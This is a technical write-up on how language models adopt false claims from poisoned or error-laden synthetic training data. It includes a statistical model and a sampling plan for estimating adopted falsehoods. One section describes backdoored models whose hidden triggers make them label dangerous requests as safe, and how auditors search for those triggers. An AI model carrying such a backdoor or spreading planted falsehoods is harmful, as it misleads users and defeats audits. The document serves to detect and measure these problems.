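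A single count of errors would have hidden the effect of the false posts. The misled models gave the wrong number of people charged with deliberately lighting fires in 17 of 36 answers, and models trained on corrected posts did so in 18 of 36. But the arrest claim appeared in 15 answers from the misled models and only 3 from the others.

The main weakness is that the claim may not appear in a model's answers. If a falsehood appears in a fraction *r* of answers, the chance of missing it in *n* answers is (1 − *r*)^*n*. At the bushfire rate of 42%, six answers are enough for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but at 1% it takes about 300. A language model or a knowledge graph can do some of the grading, but the knowledge-graph screen for medical text also flagged many harmless passages.

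### Comparing two versions of a model

Testers can sometimes find the topic of recent training without guessing it. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through models before and after fine-tuning, and averaged the difference in the models' internal values over the first five tokens. They translated this difference into words, and also added it to the fine-tuned model's internal values to see what the model would write. The results often resembled the training data, even though the web texts were unrelated to it.

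An AI agent used these results to try to work out what each of 33 models had been trained on. Twenty of the models had learned false facts. With five questions to the models, the agent identified at least the broad subject for 91% of them. An agent without the internal measurements managed 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with the measurements got most of the specific details right for only 30% of the models.

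A trace of cake recipes shows that someone trained the model on baking, but true baking advice would probably leave a similar trace, so the tester still has to find out which claims are false. The traces also weakened considerably when Minder and colleagues added one ordinary document for every ten false ones. With equal amounts of each, the agents' average grade no longer rose above the level for naming the subject, although the models still largely accepted the false facts. False text that makes up 0.001% of a pretraining corpus would be far more diluted than that.

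Harmful fine-tuning data may be detectable from a model's parameters. Yang and colleagues found that in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the largest values in the parameters added by fine-tuning grew with the share of harmful examples. However, they compared only 0%, 50% and 100% harmful data, and a tester would need a copy fine-tuned on clean data to know what size is normal.

Comparing answers requires no access to a model's internals, but most of the changes in answers may be ordinary forgetting. Tian and Rizoiu's four original capital and spleen models, two truthful and two misled, all gave wrong answers to the same 440 MMLU questions that the untrained model had answered correctly.

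### Screening for corrupted models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 corrupted models to find out what an auditor can discover without the training data or a trusted clean version. Most misbehave when a prompt contains a trigger. The auditor knows which behaviour to look for, such as labelling dangerous requests as safe, but not what triggers it.

The most successful method tried about 24,000 tokens in turn and ranked them by how often they produced the behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. This was easier than a real audit, because Hughes and colleagues had put the trigger on the list of candidates. Three search methods that were more elaborate never found the trigger. In some models, almost any token produced the behaviour. In one, 97% of randomly chosen candidates made the model label a dangerous request as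 safe. Such a model is clearly unreliable, but the test can't show whether it has a planted trigger.

A false belief about vaccines has no trigger for an auditor to find. The closest case in *ToxScreen* is a group of models that write negatively about one famous person whenever that person comes up. Searching for tokens doesn't help unless the auditor already suspects that person, just as an auditor looking for a false claim has to know its topic.

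Scores on one ordinary benchmark, TruthfulQA, did differ by up to 10 points from those of matched clean copies, while average accuracy over four benchmarks stayed within about 2.5 points. TruthfulQA scores fell in models trained to comply with harmful requests and rose in those trained to write negatively, so a tester would have to treat a change in either direction as a warning. But the comparison uses a clean copy, which the auditor in this scenario doesn't have. Scores also barely changed in the *Layer of Truth* models, which had learned false facts, so a normal score is no evidence that a model hasn't adopted false claims.

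Choosing which topics to test is therefore a large part of the work. A developer who has the training data can search it for disputed claims, estimate what fraction of the statements on each topic are false, and write probes for the topics with the highest fractions. An outside tester can start from fact-checkers' lists of common false claims. Both methods will probably miss a falsehood that nobody has recorded.

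## Estimating adopted falsehoods from the error rate of a synthetic corpus

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic corpora, which are text written by another model (the teacher). Suppose a check of such a corpus finds that 2% of its statements are false. That figure is a share of statements, while the lowest dose in the vaccine experiment, 0.001%, was a share of training tokens, so the corpus does not necessarily contain 2,000 times that dose.

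The planted articles were all about vaccines and made up roughly 1.3% of the text on that subject. If a 2% error rate were spread evenly over the whole corpus, the share of vaccine text that was false would be nearly the same. But the planted articles all biased the model in the same direction, while a teacher's scattered mistakes would mostly contradict one another.

### From a share of statements to a number of claims

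Suppose claim *i* appears *n*ᵢ times in the corpus, and the teacher gets it wrong with probability *e*ᵢ each time. The measured error rate is then an average weighted by how often each claim appears:

average error rate = Σ *n*ᵢ*e*ᵢ / Σ *n*ᵢ

If the errors are independent, the number of false statements *X*ᵢ follows a binomial distribution with mean *n*ᵢ*e*ᵢ. A model adopts the falsehood only if it sees the false statement often enough to learn it, and if false statements make up enough of the text on that claim to beat the true ones. With a count threshold *m* and a topic-share threshold *s*,

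expected adopted falsehoods = Σ P(*X*ᵢ ≥ *m* and *X*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ > *s*)

The examples below use *s* = 50%, the value that frequency matching predicts when all false statements agree and the model doesn't already know the fact. The value of *m* depends on the size of the model and the length of training.

The average error rate doesn't determine this sum. Here are three invented corpora, each with 10,000 claims, 200 statements per claim and 40,000 false statements in total:

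| How the errors are distributed | False statements per affected claim | Claims with a false majority |
|---|---|---|
| Every claim is wrong 2% of the time | About 4 of 200 | 0 |
| 2% of claims are wrong every time | 200 of 200 | 200 |
| The errors are spread as damagingly as possible | 101 of 200 | 396 |

In the first corpus, the chance that any given claim has a false majority is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰. The third corpus reaches the upper limit for a 2% average error rate when all claims are equally common. A false majority requires at least half of a claim's statements to be false, so at most 2% / 50% = 4% of claims can have one. The average error rate therefore sets an upper limit on the share of claims with a false majority, but no lower limit above zero.

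Even the upper limit fails when some claims are much more common than others. Suppose a corpus states 1,000 common claims 1,000 times each and 10,000 rare claims 10 times each, for a total of 1.1 million statements. At a 2% error rate, 22,000 of those statements are false. If the errors are concentrated so that every statement of an affected claim is false, they make 22 claims wrong (0.2% of all claims) when they affect only common claims, and 2,200 (20%) when they affect only rare ones.

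### Rare claims

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that a model's hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least the fraction of facts that appeared only once in its training data. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appeared once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The result covers only models before post-training, which may teach a model to admit that it doesn't know. Still, it suggests that a teacher model writing a synthetic corpus from memory makes most of its mistakes on obscure facts, where there are few correct statements elsewhere to counter them.

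For a rare claim, even independent errors can produce a false majority by chance. At a 2% error rate, the probabilities are:

| Statements of the claim | All errors give the same false answer | Errors split among four equally likely false answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0.008% | 0.0006% |

(The last column counts cases in which one false answer appears more often than the true one.)

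For three statements, the first figure is 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³. The risk falls quickly as the number of statements grows, and it falls faster when the errors disagree. A model is also unlikely to learn either the true or the false version of a fact from one to three statements, so most of these false majorities would have little effect in a single pass through the corpus. This changes if the developer repeats the documents.

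### Measured error rates

Published error rates for synthetic text range from a few percent to 40%, but they count different things.

| Text | What the rate counts | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real web documents | Documents with a factual error | 1.8% |
| New documents from a 3-billion-parameter model, larger run | Documents with a factual error | 8.7% |
| The same method, smaller run | Documents with a factual error | 15.1% |
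| EntiGraph | Checkable sentences that are false | 5.6% |
| RePro's best rephraser | Points in the original that the new version omits or contradicts | About 5% |
| Advice on studying abroad | Answers with a factual error | 27.5–40% |

The first three rates come from *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who trained a model on pairs of related web documents to write a new document from an existing one. They then had a language model judge 10,000 real documents and 10,000 from each of two synthetic runs. About a third of the documents were opinions or private matters with no facts to check. Among the rest, the error rates were 2.6% for real documents, 12.7% for the larger synthetic run and 23.0% for the smaller one. The larger run started from five times as much real text.

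The judge gave one verdict per document, so these rates can't be compared directly with a 2% rate per statement. One of the published examples, an article about the footballer Frank Lampard, contains three errors but counts as one faulty document. If each checkable document makes 20 factual statements, a document error rate of 12.7% means that 0.6% of statements are false if each faulty document has one error, and 1.9% if each has three.

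The judge also received only the document, without any reference texts. A rate of 1.8% seems low for ordinary web pages, so the judge probably missed many errors. The differences between the groups are more reliable than the rates themselves, unless the judge treats machine-written text differently.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports how often sentences were factual in text from EntiGraph, a method that writes new text about how the people and things in a source document are related. Just over half of the sentences were subjective. Of the others, 94.4% were factual, which gives an error rate of 5.6%, with a 95% interval from 1.4% to 11.1%. The widths of the published intervals imply a sample of only about 150 sentences, so the error rate is probably based on about four false ones.

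Rephrased text needs a different measure because it should match an original. Yu and Xiong (2025), in *RePro*, trained small models to rewrite web pages in better prose without changing their meaning. They broke each original into key points and checked whether the new version supported, omitted or contradicted each one. Over 30,000 passages, their best rephraser's versions supported 95% of the key points. This check measures fidelity to the original rather than truth, so a faithfully copied error counts as a success. It also ignores any details that the rephraser invents.

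Invented or altered details can be hard to notice. In *Where Does the Signal Live?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite French medical web pages in other styles and told it not to invent facts. In one example, a forum exchange about essential oils for bronchitis becomes a pharmacist's information sheet. The paper describes this rewrite as adding no clinical facts, but the original lists calophyllum as a vegetable oil ("HV") and the new version calls it an essential oil. In another example, a parent writes that a newborn had tubes everywhere, and the rewritten clinical note specifies intubation. The pharmacist's sheet also presents a forum user's advice as professional guidance, which matters because models tend to favour formal sources.

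The highest error rate comes from the smallest check. Hosen (2025), in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, examined 2,676 conversations about studying abroad written by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. Of 40 randomly chosen answers, 11 contained a clearly false claim, or 16 if less certain errors are included. Because the sample was so small, the 95% intervals for these two rates together run from 16% to 55%. The developer's automatic quality checks had found no duplicates or formatting errors, but they did not test whether the answers were true.

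### Why some errors repeat

None of these rates separates errors that repeat from errors that vary. How often the same error repeats depends partly on how the teacher model generates text.

If the software samples from the teacher's probabilities, *e*ᵢ is the teacher's probability for the false answer, and false answers form a majority mainly where the teacher has adopted the falsehood.

Developers often change these probabilities with a setting called temperature. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares the odds, so answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 appear about 69% and 31% of the time. Another common setting, top-p, removes the least likely options. At a top-p of 0.9, a one-token answer with a probability of 0.95 appears every time, whether it is right or wrong. Both settings can lower the average error rate while making the remaining errors more consistent. Yu and Xiong used a temperature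 of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, as did Yang, Zhang and colleagues.

Errors also repeat when many documents share a source. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens made from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. The pipeline turns each source passage into 100 training examples. If the passage is wrong, all 100 are likely to be wrong, whereas a misreading by the teacher model may affect only one. One model trained on 158 billion tokens, about two passes through the corpus, so its training could have included the same source error about 200 times.

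The binomial formula should therefore count independent attempts rather than sentences. Suppose a teacher summarizes an article, with a 2% chance of getting a given fact wrong, and then writes 100 versions of the summary. If the versions copy it faithfully, the chance of a false majority is 2%, the same as for a single statement, because the teacher had only one chance to make the mistake. But if the summary is wrong, the model trains on the false claim 100 times, which may be enough to learn it.

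Repeated passes through the training data have the same effect. Huang and colleagues made only one new version of each medical page, but by their word counts, one of their models went through the combined corpus about 40 times in its first phase of training. Repetition multiplies false and true statements by the same factor, so it doesn't change the topic share, but it can lift a rare claim over the count threshold.

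Templates can spread an error across many claims. Hosen's question templates combined degrees and universities at random, which produced degrees that don't exist, such as an "MS in Data Science at Harvard Medical School". Gemini then wrote detailed entry requirements for them. Each nonexistent degree might appear only a few times, but answers throughout the corpus assume that whatever degree the user mentions is real. The fine-tuned model later described how to get into a "Bachelor of Medicine" at Stanford, which has no such degree. A calculation that treats every claim separately would miss this kind of error.

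### Mixing and filtering

Developers usually mix synthetic text with human text and filter both. For one claim, let *F* and *T* be the numbers of false and true statements in the synthetic text, *a* and *b* the fractions of each that survive filtering, and *H* the number of true statements in the human text. Then

false share = *aF* / (*aF* + *bT* + *H*)

All the counts include repeated passes over the same document. Suppose the synthetic text states a claim 100 times and gets it wrong every time, nothing is filtered out, and the human text gives the true version five times. If the model sees every document once, the false share is 100/105, or 95%. In their smaller run, Yang, Zhang and colleagues instead used each synthetic document once and repeated the real ones 12.5 times. The five true statements then count as 62.5, and the false share falls to 62%. With ten true statements, it would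 fall below half, to 44%.

The ratio of human to synthetic text therefore varies by claim, even in a mixture with equal amounts of both, like the one in *RePro*. Human text easily outweighs a synthetic error about the capital of France, but it may contain nothing about an obscure enzyme.

Graf and colleagues estimate the fraction that survives filtering by multiplying the probabilities that a document passes each stage, with each probability measured on the documents that passed the stage before. In simulated web pages, short planted passages survived text extraction 71.9% of the time. Of the pages that remained, 28.8% passed a set of simple rules, 40.4% of those passed the language filters, and 47.1% of those passed a quality classifier. The three filters together let through 5.5% of the pages left after extraction, so about 4% survived all four stages.

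Ordinary text of the same kind passed the filters 7.2% of the time, and the researchers didn't consider the difference significant. Even if the difference were real, filtering would lower a false share of 2% only to about 1.5%. The filters greatly reduce the number of false statements, but they remove true ones at nearly the same rate. Filtering therefore matters much more for the count threshold than for the share of statements on a topic that are false. The estimate comes from one open pipeline, used for the Dolma 3 corpus, and other developers may filter differently.

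Synthetic text rarely loses that much to filtering. Huang and colleagues filtered their rewritten pages only for language and repetition, and kept 92% to 98% of them, depending on the source. Rewriting can also remove some false claims, but fluent ones are much more likely to survive than obvious nonsense. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase web pages in the style of Wikipedia, 65.3% of the planted claims that one company or product was better than another survived, while strings of random characters almost never did.

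Later training may reduce the effect further. In Graf and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter models, planted text making up 0.1% of tokens shifted preferences by 19.0 points after pretraining, and the shift fell to 2.6 points after fine-tuning on ordinary conversations. In their smallest models, it fell from 18.6 to 7.4 points. But Zhang and colleagues found that planted comparisons persisted through post-training, so it is hard to choose one value for this factor. An estimate should at least be labeled as applying to either the pretrained model or the finished assistant.

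### Models trained on text with a measured error rate

Few experiments both measure a corpus's error rate and train a model on it. In the smaller run by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 37.5% of the training tokens were synthetic. If synthetic and real documents are about equally long, 6.8% of the documents in that run contained an error, compared with 1.8% for a model trained only on repeated real text. The model trained partly on synthetic text nevertheless averaged 2.3 points higher accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks. In the larger run, the share of documents with errors rose only from 1.8% to 2.7%, and accuracy improved by 0.8 points.

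Text with more errors can thus improve a model's general scores, though these scores are a poor measure of adopted falsehoods. The training schedule also limited the damage, because an error in a synthetic document appeared once, while one in a real document appeared 12.5 times. Few of the synthetic documents' falsehoods would have passed the count threshold unless the documents repeated one another's errors.

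Hosen's experiment is closer to a direct test. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned on three passes through the conversations, made four confirmed factual errors on 50 questions where the original model made none. The search for errors covered only the most sensitive questions on which a judge had scored the two models differently, so four is a minimum. All four kinds of error also occurred in the training data. For example, the model said that international students in Australia become eligible for the public health scheme Medicare after six months, when they generally aren't eligible. A training answer had made the same kind of error, giving the wait as 12 months.

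The training data could therefore explain the errors, but the experiment can't show how much the fine-tuning contributed. Measuring that would require a matched control model trained on corrected versions of the same answers. Hosen proposes a related test comparing the model's error rates on subjects where the training answers were right and where they were wrong.

Without such a control, little can be inferred about a corpus from a trained model's error rate. *It's All Training* asked models trained on SYNTH about 500 subjects from the source articles and compared each statement with the article. Among statements that the article either supported or contradicted, the error rate was 57% for the smallest model, which has 56 million parameters, 35% for one with about 320 million, and 21% for one with about 600 million. The models trained on the same corpus for different lengths of time, so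 the large differences must come mainly from how well they learned it. Most of the smallest model's errors were not copied from the text.

### A worked example

A hypothetical corpus contains 1 million claims, each stated 100 times, with an average error rate of 2%. If every error is independent, almost no claim is stated incorrectly more often than correctly. The estimate therefore depends on the *systematic share*, the fraction of false statements that come from claims the teacher always gets wrong. With a systematic share of 20%, the teacher always gets 1,000,000 × 2% × 20% = 4,000 claims wrong.

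Three more factors reduce that number. Human text outweighs some of the errors, filtering or rewriting removes others, and the model fails to learn some of the rest. For simplicity, the example treats these factors as independent and assumes that a filter removes either every statement of a false claim or none of them.

| Input | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematic share of errors | 5% | 20% | 80% |
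| Consistently wrong claims that human text doesn't outweigh | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| Of those, claims that survive filtering and rewriting | 65% | 80% | 95% |
| Of those, claims the model learns | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| **Expected adopted falsehoods** | **81** | **1,120** | **13,680** |

The range for filtering is based on measurements of how many claims survive rewriting and how many documents survive light filtering. The other ranges are assumptions. After training on sixteen copies of a biography, one 8-billion-parameter model could recall its details when prompted with the rest of the text, so 100 statements could well be enough for a large model. A smaller model might learn only some of the claims.

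Simply taking 2% of the claims would give 20,000 adopted falsehoods, more than even the high estimate. The low and high estimates differ by a factor of almost 170. Changing one input at a time, with the others at their middle values, shows where most of that range comes from:

| Input changed | Adopted falsehoods, low to high | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic share | 280 to 4,480 | 16 |
| Human text | 560 to 2,016 | 3.6 |
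| Learning | 800 to 1,600 | 2 |
| Filtering and rewriting | 910 to 1,330 | 1.5 |

The systematic share is the largest source of uncertainty in the estimate because the published error rates don't measure it, which leaves its range wide. The average error rate could be the second largest. This example treats the 2% as known, but a sample as small as the one for EntiGraph would leave it uncertain by a factor of eight.

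The example also leaves out claims that the teacher gets wrong about half the time. These could matter a great deal, because each one accounts for fewer false statements than a claim that is always wrong, so the same error rate can cover more of them.

### A sampling plan

The systematic share can be measured by checking several statements of the same claim. If one statement is false, the probability that another randomly chosen statement of that claim is also false is

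repeat rate = average of *e*ᵢ² / average of *e*ᵢ

where the averages give each claim equal weight. With a 2% error rate, the repeat rate is 2% if every claim has the same risk of error and 100% if all errors are systematic.

Two statements per claim aren't enough to estimate how many claims the corpus gets mostly wrong. A repeat rate of about 50% could mean that 1% of claims are always stated wrongly and the other errors are scattered, or that 4% of claims are stated wrongly half the time. With 200 independent statements per claim, most statements would be false for about 1% of claims in the first case and 1.9% in the second.

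The following plan takes about 2,400 checks:

1. **Draw 2,000 claims.** Randomly chosen sentences favour common claims, so group the sentences by claim first, and sample common and rare claims separately if their error rates are likely to differ.
2. **Check one random statement of each claim against a reliable source.** At a 2% error rate, about 40 will be false. This gives a 95% interval for the average of about 1.5% to 2.7%.
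3. **For each false one, check nine more statements of the same claim.** Take them at random from across the corpus, so that they cover different wordings and document types.
4. **Record what each false statement says.** The errors may agree on one false answer or split among several.
5. **Count the claims with a false majority among the nine new statements.** Leave out the first statement, which is in the group only because it was false.

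Suppose that 26 of the 40 claims have isolated errors, 10 are wrong in all nine new statements, and four are wrong about 60% of the time. The 14 claims with false majorities then account for 35% of the false statements, with a 95% interval of roughly 22% to 50%. The top of that range is a little more than twice the bottom, compared with sixteen times in the worked example.

Estimating the number of such claims requires weighting each one by 1/*e*ᵢ, because a claim that is wrong 60% of the time had only a 60% chance of failing the first check. The weighted total is 10 + 4/0.6, or 16.7 claims out of 2,000. That is 0.83%, or about 8,300 in a corpus of 1 million. With middle values for the other three inputs, the model would adopt about 2,300 falsehoods. Claims with error rates near 50% need more than nine further checks, because a small sample can easily put them on the wrong side of the threshold.

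Varying the wording in step 3 matters because a model's errors can depend on phrasing. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) deals with models that answer a question correctly but get a paraphrase of it wrong. Nine near-copies of one sentence could therefore make an error look systematic even if other documents state the fact correctly.

In step 4, the checker should record the specific detail and the assumption behind it. The two false answers about Medicare both assume that students become eligible by waiting, but they give different waiting periods, so a search for exact matches would treat them as separate errors. If the corpus records which source passage, prompt or template produced each document, the checker can also see whether the false statements share an origin. Correcting one passage or template may remove hundreds of them.

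A language model can do the first round of checks, but if this judge wrongly rejects 1% of true statements, it adds about 20 false alarms to the 40 real errors. If those false alarms are scattered, they make the systematic share look too low. It is more serious if the judge has learned the same falsehood as the teacher, because it may then approve every repetition. Hosen lowered this risk by using a judge from a different model family and checking disputed claims against outside sources, but models from different developers often learn from the same web pages. A person should therefore also check some of the statements the judge accepted, especially those about obscure facts.
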